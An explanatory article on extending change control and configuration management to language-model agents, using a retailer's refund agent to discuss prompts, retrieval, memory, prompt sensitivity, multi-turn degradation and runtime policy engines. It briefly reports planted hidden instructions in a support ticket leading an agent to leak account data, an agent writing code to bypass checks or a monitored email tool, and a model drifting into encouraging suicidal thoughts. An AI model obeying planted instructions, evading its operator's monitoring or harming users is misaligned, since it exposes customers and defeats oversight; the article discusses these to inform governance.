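# Treating runtime inputs as configuration changes in AI change management

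## What change control assumes, and what configures a language-model system

Configuration management is the practice of recording what a system consists of and controlling how it changes. Aerospace engineers use it to keep a product and its documents in agreement, and IT departments use it for servers, networks and software. Its best-known part is change control, the procedure by which an organisation proposes, tests and approves a change before making it. Change control assumes that a system that has passed its tests will keep behaving as it did in them until somebody changes its configuration.

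Applications built on large language models fit that assumption poorly. A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece of text (a token) from all the text before it. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine those predictions, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next while the preceding text changes. A shop's AI assistant may treat a refund request differently after its search finds a newly written help page, even though nobody has changed the code or the weights. The assistant's operator has to decide which inputs to handle as changes to the system and what that would involve.

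### The four functions

The standards differ in scope, but *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessada-Vial, 2026) finds the same four functions in IEEE 828, ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 and the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge: identification, change control, status accounting and audit. NASA's systems engineering handbook adds planning as a fifth. To see what these functions involve, suppose a retailer runs an ordinary server that its staff use to look up customers' orders.

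Identification means choosing the components to control and giving each a name and a version. Each controlled component is called a configuration item, and it also needs an owner who is responsible for it. On the order server, the items might be the operating system, the lookup application and the firewall's rule set. How finely to divide a system is a matter of judgement. The *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems*, from the US standards institute NIST and last updated in 2019, notes that one organisation may treat all its laptops as a single item while another tracks each laptop. The retailer's baseline is the set of versions it has evaluated and approved, such as application 3.1 with rule set 57 on a particular release of the operating system.

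Suppose a warehouse needs access to a company's server, which requires a new firewall rule. Change control, as NIST describes it, has nine steps. Someone requests the change, and someone records the request. The organisation then decides whether this type of change needs control at all. If it does, staff analyse the likely effect on security, test the rule and take the results to a configuration control board, a small group that can approve or refuse the change. After approval, an administrator installs the rule, and someone verifies that it was installed as intended and closes the request. Such caution is sensible, because one bad firewall rule can lock a company out of its own system and configuration is often kept where nobody tests it, as noted in Google's *Configuration Design and Best Practices*, a chapter for people who design and maintain infrastructure systems.

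Status accounting records which versions are current, which preceded them, and which requests are still open. The retailer can use these records to find out which rules were in force last Tuesday. An audit compares the records with the actual system. Madachy, Snoderly and colleagues describe audits as independent evaluations in *Configuration Management*, so someone other than the person who installed the rule should confirm that the firewall is running rule set 58.

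Control, status accounting and audit all depend on identification because they work on what it produces, according to US Department of Defense guidance quoted in a NASA software handbook. If nobody has listed a component, it has no version for a board to approve or an auditor to check. This matters for language models because much of the text that influences them is never listed.

### Three routes, and the data that needs none

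Few organisations send every change to a board. ITIL, a widely used framework for running IT services, sorts changes into three routes, which Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a university's guide for its own staff, sets out:

- A standard change is routine, low in risk and well documented. The organisation authorises the whole type in advance, and nobody assesses each instance afresh. On the order server, the daily update of antivirus signatures would qualify.
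- A normal change goes through assessment, authorisation and scheduling, with more scrutiny where the risk is higher. The warehouse's firewall rule belongs here.
- An emergency change cannot wait. If attackers are getting in through an open port, the administrator closes it after a hurried approval, and the full documentation and review come later.

Two details of these routes matter for language models. NIST expects staff to test and document even pre-approved changes before making them. Normal changes need not go to a committee. According to Metro State, ITIL 4 encourages organisations to delegate authorisation to peer reviewers or automated tests.

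Some changes need not take any of the three routes. NIST lets an organisation exempt some types of change from control altogether, such as updates to the content of a database, the creation of user accounts, and users' own files. Thousands of new orders may reach the retailer's server in a day, and none is a configuration change. Each organisation decides exactly where the exemption begins. NIST's catalogue of security controls requires it to determine and document the types of change it controls, in an entry reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*.

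The exemption is safe for the order server because an order can change what a page displays but not which rules the application follows. Google divides a system into software, configuration and the data set it works on, but says these are often far from clearly separated. For example, a database may hold stored procedures, which are code. In ordinary software, engineers can still usually tell which category a given part belongs to.

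*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) identifies an assumption behind such arrangements in model risk management, the discipline by which financial institutions govern the models they rely on. The assumption is that a model has a stable identity between reviews, with the same weights, input schema and output contract until an explicit change event. The paper argues that systems built on language models can depart from this without any such event, when somebody edits a prompt outside change control, the documents the system searches change, or the supplier updates the model. A supplier's update is still a change in the ordinary sense, although someone else makes it. Changes to the documents are harder to classify. A new document would be database content on NIST's list, and therefore exempt.

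### What goes into the context

For example, a retailer might run a refund agent, in which a language model talks to customers and can call tools to act for them. The agent holds 20,000 conversations a day, each with 6 user turns, and calls the model once per turn. For every turn, it retrieves 4 passages from the retailer's policies and help pages. It has 12 tools, including one that looks up an order and one that issues a refund, and it keeps a memory for each customer.

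The model retains nothing from one call to the next. For each call, the harness (everything around the model that shapes its behaviour, from prompts and tools to control code) assembles the context, the text from which the model generates its response.

| Part of the context | Who writes it | How long it lasts | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The retailer | Until the retailer edits it | 1, in every call |
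| Tool descriptions | The retailer or a tool's supplier | Until one of them edits it | 12, in every call |
| Retrieved passages | Authors of policies and help pages | The selection lasts one turn; the page lasts until an edit | 4 per turn |
| Memory | The agent, from earlier conversations | Until the agent or the retailer alters or deletes it | 1 per customer |
| Conversation | The customer and the agent | Until the conversation ends | 6 user turns, with the replies |
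| Tool replies | The retailer's order and payment systems | Until the conversation ends | Varies with the request |

The system prompt holds the operator's standing instructions, such as a rule that the agent must check the purchase date before it offers a refund. It may not exist as a single text until the application runs. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent, OpenDev, that assembles its system prompt at start-up. A component checks each section's condition against the current environment, drops the sections whose conditions fail, sorts the rest by priority and joins them. Change control for a system like that should cover the sections, the conditions and the code that joins them.

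Parties other than the operator also give standing instructions. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a "prompt stack" in which the model's supplier sets rules that nobody downstream may override, the application's developer adds instructions within those rules, and users may set lasting preferences, which have the least authority. People at one level often cannot see what those at another have written. The paper notes that developers already use such instructions as configuration layers.

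A tool description gives the model a tool's name, purpose and arguments, and the model uses that text to select tools. Bousetouane (2026), in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, therefore classes tool schemas as behavioural instructions, though they are easy to mistake for documentation. If the retailer changes "issues a refund" to "issues a refund to a dissatisfied customer", the refund tool's code stays the same, but the model has different guidance on when to use it.

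Retrieved passages come from a search over an index of documents, usually with the customer's latest message as the query. The passages placed in the context therefore depend on both what the customer wrote and what the index held at that moment. With memory, the agent might note that a customer prefers store credit, and the harness might place that note in a new conversation months later. Memory and the document index are both persistent state, which is information that outlives one conversation and can affect later ones.

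Bousetouane uses "context assembly" for the process that decides, at run time, what enters the context, in what order, with what priority and under what trust boundary. The code that does this is an ordinary configuration item, but most of the text passing through it is runtime input, which the retailer's staff have never read.

### Behaviour as a distribution

Write $\theta$ for the weights, $c$ for the context and $y$ for the output, a sequence of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_n$. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software draws one, and the process repeats with that token appended. The output is therefore a draw from a distribution:

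$$y \sim P_\theta(\,\cdot \mid c), \qquad P_\theta(y \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_\theta(y_i \mid c,\, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Sampling settings such as temperature, which governs how often the software picks a less likely token, also shape the distribution; take them as fixed. For the refund agent the context is

$$c = A(s, d, r, m, h, u)$$

with $s$ for the system prompt, $d$ for the tool descriptions, $r$ for the retrieved passages, $m$ for the memory, $h$ for the conversation so far with any tool replies, and $u$ for the customer's latest message. $A$ is the assembly code.

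Two customers with identical contexts may therefore get different answers even though nothing has changed. The claim "The agent behaves as it did when we approved it" can only describe the distribution of responses, so one response can't show whether it is true.

The other consequence concerns the terms to the right of the bar. In *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*, which reviews more than 1,400 papers, Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025) hold that the information a model receives when it runs fundamentally determines its performance. *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model* (2026) gives a version of the formula for agents, in which the next action is drawn from a distribution that depends on $\theta$ and the history so far. That history is a single list that starts with a contract defining the tools, the formats and the task's policies, followed by the task itself and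 then alternating observations and actions. A change manager would classify the contract as configuration and the observations as data, but in the formula both are entries in the same list, and the probability of the next action depends on the whole list.

A change manager could try to restore the line between configuration and data by fixing $\theta$, $A$, $s$ and $d$ as the configuration, treating the rest as data, and approving the resulting function of $r$, $m$, $h$ and $u$. This is reasonable, but there is no mathematical reason to prefer that division over any other. Fixing the memory too would give a different function for every customer, and fixing the first five turns of a conversation would give the function that handles the sixth. At that sixth turn, the customer's opening message and the retailer's system prompt have the same status in the expression, because both are earlier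 text that conditions the response to what comes next.

On the order server, the programmer keeps rules and orders in separate channels. The firewall reads its rules from the rule set, so an order containing the words "open port 22" does not open the port. Data is sometimes run as commands, as when an attacker types database commands into a search box, but programmers treat this as a bug and know how to fix it. In a language model's context, the rules and the order arrive as tokens in one sequence. Writing about security, Bousetouane argues that trusted and untrusted tokens pass through the same inference mechanism, so labels and delimiters in the text do not completely separate them.

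Suppliers train models to give some instructions priority over others, and special markers in the context show whether a passage comes from the operator or the user, so the distinction has some basis. But the markers are themselves tokens in $c$, and the priority is a learned tendency in $\theta$ that holds only as far as the training does. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers on system-level instructions and found contradictory claims about how far that is. A firmer separation is possible only in the harness, outside the expression. If the refund tool's code blocks payouts larger than what the customer paid, no wording in any message, passage or memory will raise that limit.

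### The literal claim

Taken literally, the idea under examination is that every runtime input is a configuration change. The argument starts from Google's loose definition of configuration as "a human-computer interface for modifying system behavior". A new message, passage or memory entry replaces $c$ with some other context $c'$, and in general $P_\theta(\,\cdot \mid c')$ differs from $P_\theta(\,\cdot \mid c)$. The size of the difference in practice is an empirical matter, but the definition sets no minimum. Quessada-Vial instead distinguishes a governed configuration from any one execution of it. Whether such a distinction can be maintained is a policy question that the formula does not settle.

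If every runtime input counts as a configuration change, the refund agent's configuration changes at least 600,000 times a day, or about seven times a second. Its 20,000 daily conversations of 6 turns each bring in 120,000 user messages and require as many model calls. The harness also inserts 4 retrieved passages per turn, which adds 480,000 inputs. These figures exclude tool replies and memory entries. The system prompt and the 12 tool descriptions, which the retailer would readily recognise as configuration, total 13 texts.

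## How far prompts, documents and conversations change behaviour

Researchers have to measure how much a new input changes a model's responses, because the formula does not show this. Most of their experiments so far score models on benchmark questions, so the results are more useful for deciding which kinds of input deserve attention than for predicting what one retailer's agent will do.

### Random, temporary and lasting shifts

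Suppose the refund agent refuses a customer's refund on the sixth turn of a conversation, when the retailer expected it to pay. The model may have drawn an unlikely response from an unchanged distribution. Alternatively, something earlier in the conversation may have shifted the distribution, and that effect will end with the conversation. Or somebody may have changed the configuration or the persistent state, and the effect will continue in later conversations.

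| Effect | What differs from the baseline | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Nothing in the context | It is always present |
| Temporary shift | The conversation so far | When the conversation ends |
| Lasting shift | The weights, system prompt, tools, memory or document index | When someone reverses the change |

A single refusal looks the same in all three cases, so the retailer has to repeat the request. Staff could first rerun the recorded context 50 times with the refund tool disconnected. If the agent refuses about as often as it did at approval, the refusal was probably chance. If it refuses much more often, they could make the same request in a new conversation. If the agent then agrees to pay, the earlier turns caused the refusal. If it still refuses, they could try another customer's account, because a memory entry affects only one customer, while a new system prompt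 affects everyone.

Detecting small shifts in behaviour takes many repeats. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, whether the statistician RA Fisher was great. A second version, which most readers would consider the same question, put full stops in the initials and asked whether he was "a great man". Over 168,700 responses to each version, the model answered "Yes" 87.0% of the time to the first and 94.8% to the second. A shift of that size in refund decisions would alter about 1,560 outcomes a day across the agent's 20,000 conversations.

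Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token, does not remove the randomness in practice. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, edited one earlier reply in each of 60 recorded conversations and ran each edit three times at temperature zero. The edit had the same effect (helped, hurt or made no difference) across all three runs in only 43 of the 60 conversations. They had chosen the edits with the largest effects on the first run, so some of those effects were bound to be smaller on later runs.

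### Wording and format

By 2024 researchers had shown that the wording of a prompt could have very large effects on a model's score. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks, using 6.5 million instances, and found that paraphrasing an instruction changed both the models' scores and their ranking. Cao and colleagues found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B chat, which scored 9.4% with the worst. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes both results.

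Some of this sensitivity came from the grading. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested 7 models on 6 benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On a set of science questions, Google's Gemma 2 9B scored from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The grading software compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. When a second language model instead read the written answers and judged their meaning, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

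This is good evidence that the older figures overstate the problem, but it concerns average scores. Hua and colleagues also had human graders check 3,600 answers, covering 300 questions under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. A steady average can therefore hide changes in the individual answers that customers see. An operator may also depend on software as rigid as the old graders. If a payment system expects the word "approved" and the agent starts writing "we can offer this refund", the payment fails even though the meaning is the same.

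A later test, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), altered benchmark questions without changing the correct answers and found that the type of alteration mattered a great deal. The table gives the largest fall in accuracy from each type, in points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and spacing errors | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
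|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure reflects the worst variant of its type, so a typical variant has a smaller effect. Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a model's right and wrong answers came from the form of the prompt rather than the difficulty of the question. A question adds to this estimate only if the model gets it right on some variants and wrong on others. The form of the prompt accounted for up to half of the variation. This is an upper bound because they ran each variant once and could not separate changes caused by wording from random ones.

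Newer models are steadier in some respects. Stray characters lowered the scores of the two commercial models by less than 2 points and that of Llama 3.1 8B by more than 20, although size may explain the difference as well as age. Typos lowered all four models' scores by similar amounts. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed across eight combinations of prompt and content in a test of causal reasoning.

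Letting a model reason before it answers does not reliably make it less sensitive to small changes in its input. Reasoning made several models steadier in that causal test. But *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 in its thinking mode lost 14.7 points of accuracy to keyboard typos, the largest such loss among the frontier systems tested. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that when models scored how well a robot had carried out an instruction, reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to paraphrase but Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive. An operator therefore can't assume that a newer model, or more reasoning, will make an edit to the system prompt harmless.

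### Examples, and context as a temporary weight update

Operators often put worked examples in the context, such as five past refund requests with the right decisions. A model can learn a new task from them without training, which researchers call in-context learning. *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning* (2025) reviews early work in which the choice and format of the examples greatly affected how well GPT-3 classified text. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites research that found the order of the examples also matters, but much less when long-context models receive hundreds of them.

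One theory of in-context learning is directly relevant to change control because it treats the context as a temporary change to the model's weights. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) presents the argument for a single block of a transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer is a stack of these blocks. In each block, an attention layer mixes information from the context into a vector for the current token, and a small neural network then multiplies that vector by a weight matrix $W$ and processes the result.

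1. Let $v$ be the attention layer's output for the current token without the context, and $v_c$ its output with the context. The context reaches the small network only through the difference $v_c - v$.
2. With the context present, the network computes $Wv_c$. The aim is to find a change $\Delta W$ that produces the same result from $v$ alone, so that $(W + \Delta W)v = Wv_c$.
3. The smallest change that does this is

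$$\Delta W = \frac{W(v_c - v)\,v^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

4. To check it, multiply by $v$. Since $v^{\top}v = \lVert v \rVert^2$, the fraction becomes $W(v_c - v)$, and adding $Wv$ gives $Wv_c$.

The rest of the block receives the same numbers either way, so its output is the same. For example, suppose $W$ is the two-by-two identity matrix and the context moves a token's vector from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. Then $\Delta W$ has a 1 in its lower left corner and zeros elsewhere. The same $\Delta W$ has no effect on another token whose vector is $(0, 1)$, so that token needs its own update.

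The proof requires that $v$ is not zero. This simple version covers one block without skip connections, which real models use to carry a layer's input past it. Dherin and colleagues prove a fuller version for stacked blocks. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) extend the result to every token position and to a standard form of normalisation, but still for one step of generation. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) cover the designs of Gemma, Llama and several other families. They removed a prompt from Gemma 3 1B and recalculated the weight updates for every token. With 32-bit arithmetic, the altered model produced exactly the same text as the original with its prompt.

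The hardware never computes $\Delta W$, and Goldwaser and colleagues point out that their proof does not show that a transformer works this way internally. The equivalence also holds for every context, including a customer's "thanks", however small the resulting change in behaviour, so a change manager can't use it to decide which inputs to control. But it does show that, for a given token, a prompt can have the same effect as an edit to the weights, which makes it hard to justify reviewing weight changes carefully while letting anybody edit the prompt.

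An approximate update can also outlast the prompt. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) describes turning an instruction to add or multiply three single-digit numbers into one reusable patch for Gemma 3 1B. The patched model answered all 20 new examples correctly without the instruction. These tasks are very simple, but installing such a patch changes the weights, and the effect lasts until someone removes the patch.

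### Long conversations

Many customers explain what they want a little at a time. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how this affects performance. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving school mathematics problems, and split each into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn. They tested 15 models in more than 200,000 conversations, with 10 runs for each instruction and setting.

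Performance fell by 39% on average when the information arrived over several turns, and two turns were enough to cause a drop. The models kept 95% of their performance when they received all the reworded pieces in one message, so rewording was not the main cause. When the information was spread over turns, the models often attempted a full answer too early, guessed at missing details, and then relied on their own mistaken attempts.

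Laban and colleagues defined a model's aptitude as the 90th percentile of its ten scores for each instruction, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In conversations, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. A conversation can therefore make responses more random as well as worse on average. Even with the temperature at zero for both the model and the simulated user, a gap of about 30 points remained.

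Newer models still score lower in multi-turn conversations than on complete instructions, though the drop may be smaller. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with five models and found losses including 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for the older GPT-4o and 22.4 for the small open model Qwen3-14B. The model that scored best on complete instructions did not have the smallest loss, so an operator who tests only single messages could pick the wrong model for a six-turn conversation.

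Studies closer to ordinary use also find that models score lower over several turns. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) reports that, on real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 for the first question to 59.0 for the next, and Claude Haiku's fell by 25 points within two further turns. Follow-up questions may be harder, which could explain part of the fall. In *FronTalk* (2026), a test of building web pages, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 76.1 and 73.5 on two measures in a single turn, but 42.0 and 52.1 over many turns.

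A model's own earlier replies in a conversation affect its later ones. Li and colleagues replayed 2,973 conversations, replacing every reply but the last with the word "Acknowledged". The average score rose by only 2.7 points, but scores rose by 22.3 points on tasks that call software tools and fell by 13.3 on coding. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

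Some of those reversals would have happened without any edit, since a model that failed once may succeed on a second try. Li and colleagues therefore replayed 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, both with one earlier reply edited and with no edits. The edited replays still did better, by 8.5 points on average. An operator investigating a bad conversation needs a similar control to distinguish a temporary shift from random variation.

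The harness can recover part of the loss. On four of the tasks, Laban and colleagues had the user's side repeat all earlier information at every turn, and GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 65.3, compared with 93.0 when it had the complete instruction. Code that restates the order number, purchase date and reason at each turn would modestly improve the refund agent, and would itself be a configuration item.

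Long conversations can also change a model's manner and judgement. Researchers call this persona drift, but the shift is temporary, whereas change managers use "drift" to mean a lasting departure from the baseline. According to the history in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Llama 2 70B had drifted significantly after eight rounds of talking to itself. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied three newer open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

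Lu and colleagues averaged each model's internal activity as it answered questions in its usual role as an assistant, and again as it played many other characters. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction along which they could track the model's movement during a conversation. Coding and how-to questions kept the models close to their usual role. The models moved away from it when users made emotional disclosures or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved so far that it eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its internal activity within a normal range reduced the harm.

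Most refund requests resemble the how-to questions, so persona drift may be rare in the refund agent. A retailer should still test some long conversations with upset customers, because short, polite ones would not reveal the problem.

### Documents and memory

Retrieved documents usually improve answers, but they do not prevent answers from getting worse when a question is spread over a conversation. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tests systems that search for documents before they answer, giving them each question in pieces. Retrieval produced better answers than the model's own knowledge alone. Yet every retrieval method did worse on average than when it received the complete question, and methods that performed alike on complete questions declined by different amounts.

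Splitting a question across several messages can change what an AI agent's search finds, even when the messages carry the same information. Suppose one customer writes to a retailer's agent, "refund for a kettle bought 40 days ago that stopped working", and another mentions the kettle, the date and the fault in three messages. The search may return the page on faulty goods for the first customer and the general returns page for the second. Both searches use the same index, so freezing it would not give the agent the same context for both customers. The index's version number records what the agent could have retrieved, so the retailer would need to record separately what the agent did retrieve.

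A model with memory also has to find and use the right evidence from the past. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests this for personal agents that work with text and images, by asking for the same evidence at three different states of a conversation. GPT-5 was nearly stable and answered 76 of 100 cases correctly in all three. The open models deteriorated by between 43% for Qwen3-VL-30B and 100% for the weakest. The test measures how well an agent uses stored history, not how far a new memory entry alters its later decisions.

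How long an input can affect behaviour depends on where the text is kept. A misleading sentence in a customer's message disappears from the context when the conversation ends. If the agent saves the sentence to memory, it can reappear in that customer's conversations for months. If someone puts the sentence on a help page, it can reach every customer whose question retrieves that page. Even a page that the search returns on 1% of turns would enter 1,200 contexts a day.

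The same reasoning applies to text planted on purpose. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of a support ticket with hidden instructions that lead an agent to disclose account data. The paper is conceptual and gives no success rate, and the experiments above on conversation, retrieval and memory did not test hostile text. But even if an agent follows planted instructions only occasionally, they remain a risk for as long as the ticket, page or memory entry can enter its context.

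### What inputs cannot change

Messages, documents and memory entries do not alter the model's weights, and the update described by the theory of in-context learning is not stored. A supplier might later train a new model on recorded conversations, but releasing that model would be a separate change. If the refund agent behaves differently in new conversations and its supplier has not changed the model, the retailer should check the prompts, tools, memory, documents and code.

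Inputs also cannot override permissions that software outside the model enforces. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish instructions in a prompt, which only make an action less likely, from access control, which makes it impossible. For example, an agent told never to email customer data may still do so if it has access to email.

Enforcement has to be outside the agent's reach. Kaptein and colleagues note that an agent able to write and run code could, in principle, bypass checks inside its own process. An agent might also write a function that sends email directly, avoiding the email tool its operator monitors.

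Permissions also leave much of an agent's behaviour undetermined. They usually allow or forbid an action without regard to what the agent did before it. If the refund agent may read customer records and send email, an input can lead it to send one customer's address to another, with each step permitted. Even with a cap on refunds, the wording of a conversation can affect who gets paid.

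## Deciding which inputs to handle as changes

Companies have caused some very large failures by treating an input as mere data, although treating every runtime input as a configuration change looks absurd at 600,000 inputs a day.

### The case for controlling every input

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent computers running its Falcon software a faulty file that crashed Windows. The update affected 8.5 million machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but it took ten days to get about 99% of the Windows machines back online.

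CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated Falcon. New versions of the program went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Files of detection rules had to reach customers faster, so CrowdStrike ran each one through an automatic validator and released it without those stages. It classed these files as configuration data, "not code or a kernel driver".

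CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had existed since February. The definition of one type of rule listed 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. Every earlier rule of that type had a wildcard in the last field, so the program never looked for the missing value. A rule in the July file needed that value, so the program read past the end of its list and crashed the computer. CrowdStrike had relied on the validator, a stress test in March and four earlier successful releases. It now releases every such rule in stages, starting with a canary release to a small share of machines, and gives customers more control over when and where they receive it.

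Google Cloud and Cloudflare later had similar outages. According to an incident report quoted in Willison (2025), Google had introduced new code region by region before its June 2025 outage, but the faulty part ran only when a certain policy change arrived. That change contained blank fields and spread worldwide within seconds. In November 2025, a Cloudflare data file doubled in size, went to every machine on the network, and exceeded a limit in the software, according to the company's account in Willison (2025).

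In all three outages, an input triggered a fault in software that was already in use. Earlier inputs had done no harm only because they had never reached the fault. Similarly, if a retailer's agent has read 1,000 help pages without trouble, that is weak evidence that it will handle a page on a new subject safely.

Language models arguably make the problem worse. CrowdStrike could fix its program by adding a check on the length of a list, but no such check can separate instructions from data inside a model's context. Narayanan and Nagaraj add that a traditional inventory records facts such as a model's inputs and validation status as fixed, when they depend on an agent's state while it runs. They see little use in adding fields to an inventory that people update at periodic reviews, because an agent's tools and dependencies can change between reviews. They want software to update the inventory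 continuously and to stop any agent that lacks a current validation.

### Why review cannot keep up

Suppose a reviewer spends one minute on each of the refund agent's inputs:

$$(120{,}000 \text{ messages} + 480{,}000 \text{ passages}) \times 1 \text{ minute} = 10{,}000 \text{ hours a day}$$

That would take 1,250 people working eight-hour shifts without breaks. The same people could spend 24 minutes on each of the 20,000 conversations and have 2,000 hours left over, so the retailer would do better to have them answer customers directly instead of using the agent.

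A defender of the literal claim could reasonably argue that most of the passages are repeats, so each page edit needs only one review. If the retailer's authors edit 40 pages a day, that review takes 40 minutes instead of 8,000 hours. But this moves the review from the passage to the page, and reviewing the messages would still take 2,000 hours a day. Every customer would also have to wait for an approval before every answer.

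An organisation tests a change so that it can rely on the result for as long as the change stays in place, but a message lasts for only one conversation. Software could review messages faster, and ITIL lets organisations delegate approval to automated tests, but the retailer would still have to run the agent on each message to find out how it affects the agent. By then the agent has produced a reply or proposed an action, which the retailer can check directly.

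Kaptein and colleagues point out other weaknesses in human approval. A reviewer who faces a lot of text under time pressure may approve everything. An attacker can lead an agent to the point of approval through steps that each look innocent.

If every message created a new version of the agent, nobody would have evaluated the version in use, and staff would have no stable baseline to compare its behaviour with.

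The outages are a reason to release inputs carefully when many users will share them. CrowdStrike's file reached millions of machines within 78 minutes. A customer's message reaches only one conversation, so the outages are not a reason to handle it the same way.

### What to control instead

Quessada-Vial distinguishes configuration from execution. Every artefact whose definition influences the system's behaviour belongs to the configuration, and any edit to it creates a new revision. Events during execution may inform later decisions about the configuration but cannot alter it directly. A customer's message therefore leaves the baseline unchanged, and the retailer can judge the conversation against that baseline. Memory is harder to classify, because a note that the agent writes about a customer arises during execution yet influences later behaviour much as a prompt does. Together, the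 two principles suggest that the note should have no effect until it is part of a new revision, which would be a strict rule for an agent that writes thousands of notes.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Leon Smith and colleagues, 2026) regards retrieval, learning within a session and choosing among documented tools as normal behaviour, as long as the provider foresaw, tested and documented them. The paper's hardest case is memory that accumulates across sessions and shifts the agent's behaviour, which could lead to a "substantial modification" under EU law. The authors conclude that "Runtime state must be treated as versioned architecture", which means the provider would save the tool catalogue, the memory and the policy settings at set intervals. Without these records, they argue, nobody can distinguish drift from random variation.

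A snapshot records a change without preventing it. If a harmful memory entry arrives an hour after the daily snapshot, the agent may use it for 23 hours before the next snapshot records it. Nannini and colleagues therefore also call for continuous monitoring, but concede that researchers have not yet published adequate methods for evaluating drift in multi-agent systems.

#### Checking actions against the path

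Kaptein and colleagues would check what an agent is about to do, whatever it has read. They define each policy $j$ as a function

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \in [0, 1]$$

in which $A$ is the agent and its registered details, $P_i$ is the path (the steps it has taken so far), $s^*$ is the action it proposes, and $\Sigma$ is a record that all the organisation's agents share, such as which of them have read confidential data. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action.

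For the refund agent, one policy could return 1 if the agent proposes a refund without looking up the order, and 0 otherwise. Another could return 1 if the agent is about to send an email after reading a different customer's record. Neither policy depends on how a customer words a message.

A policy engine outside the agent combines the results into one score:

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

If two policies return 0.2 and 0.1, the score is $1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.28$. Depending on the organisation's thresholds, the engine allows the action, pauses it for guidance or human approval, or blocks it. Kaptein and colleagues warn that many slight concerns can together block an action. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 give a score of 0.64. The formula also gives the probability of a violation only if the policies' violations are independent, and two policies about refunds probably overlap.

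The scores are not yet calibrated probabilities. Calibrating them would take many recorded paths with known violations, and Kaptein and colleagues say not enough are available. Their paper has no experiments, and two of its three authors work for Kyvvu, which makes this kind of policy engine. Yes-or-no rules avoid the calibration problem, and Kaptein and colleagues expect most policies to be of that type. But even good rules can miss a gradual shift in which each action stays below the threshold.

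This method supplements change control. An edit to the agent's prompt or tools changes the agent's definition, so the operator must register the agent again. The policies are also configuration. Kaptein and colleagues recommend versioning them and first running each new one in a mode that only logs what it would have done.

#### Treating adaptation as normal

Biswas, Bhatt and Vaidhyanathan (2026), in *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE*, expect an agent to go on changing after its release. Their framework, CHANGE, takes its name from six capabilities that the platform running the agent should have:

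- Contextualize: record what the agent has learned, when it learned it and how this affects its decisions.
- Harmonize: keep several agents consistent with one another as they learn.
- Anticipate: watch for early signs of drift and test a copy of the agent in a sandbox.
- Negotiate: let the agent ask a supervisor for more freedom.
- Generate: let the agent propose new tools, and test them before use.
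- Evolve: evaluate the agent periodically, and replace it if its goals no longer match the organisation's.

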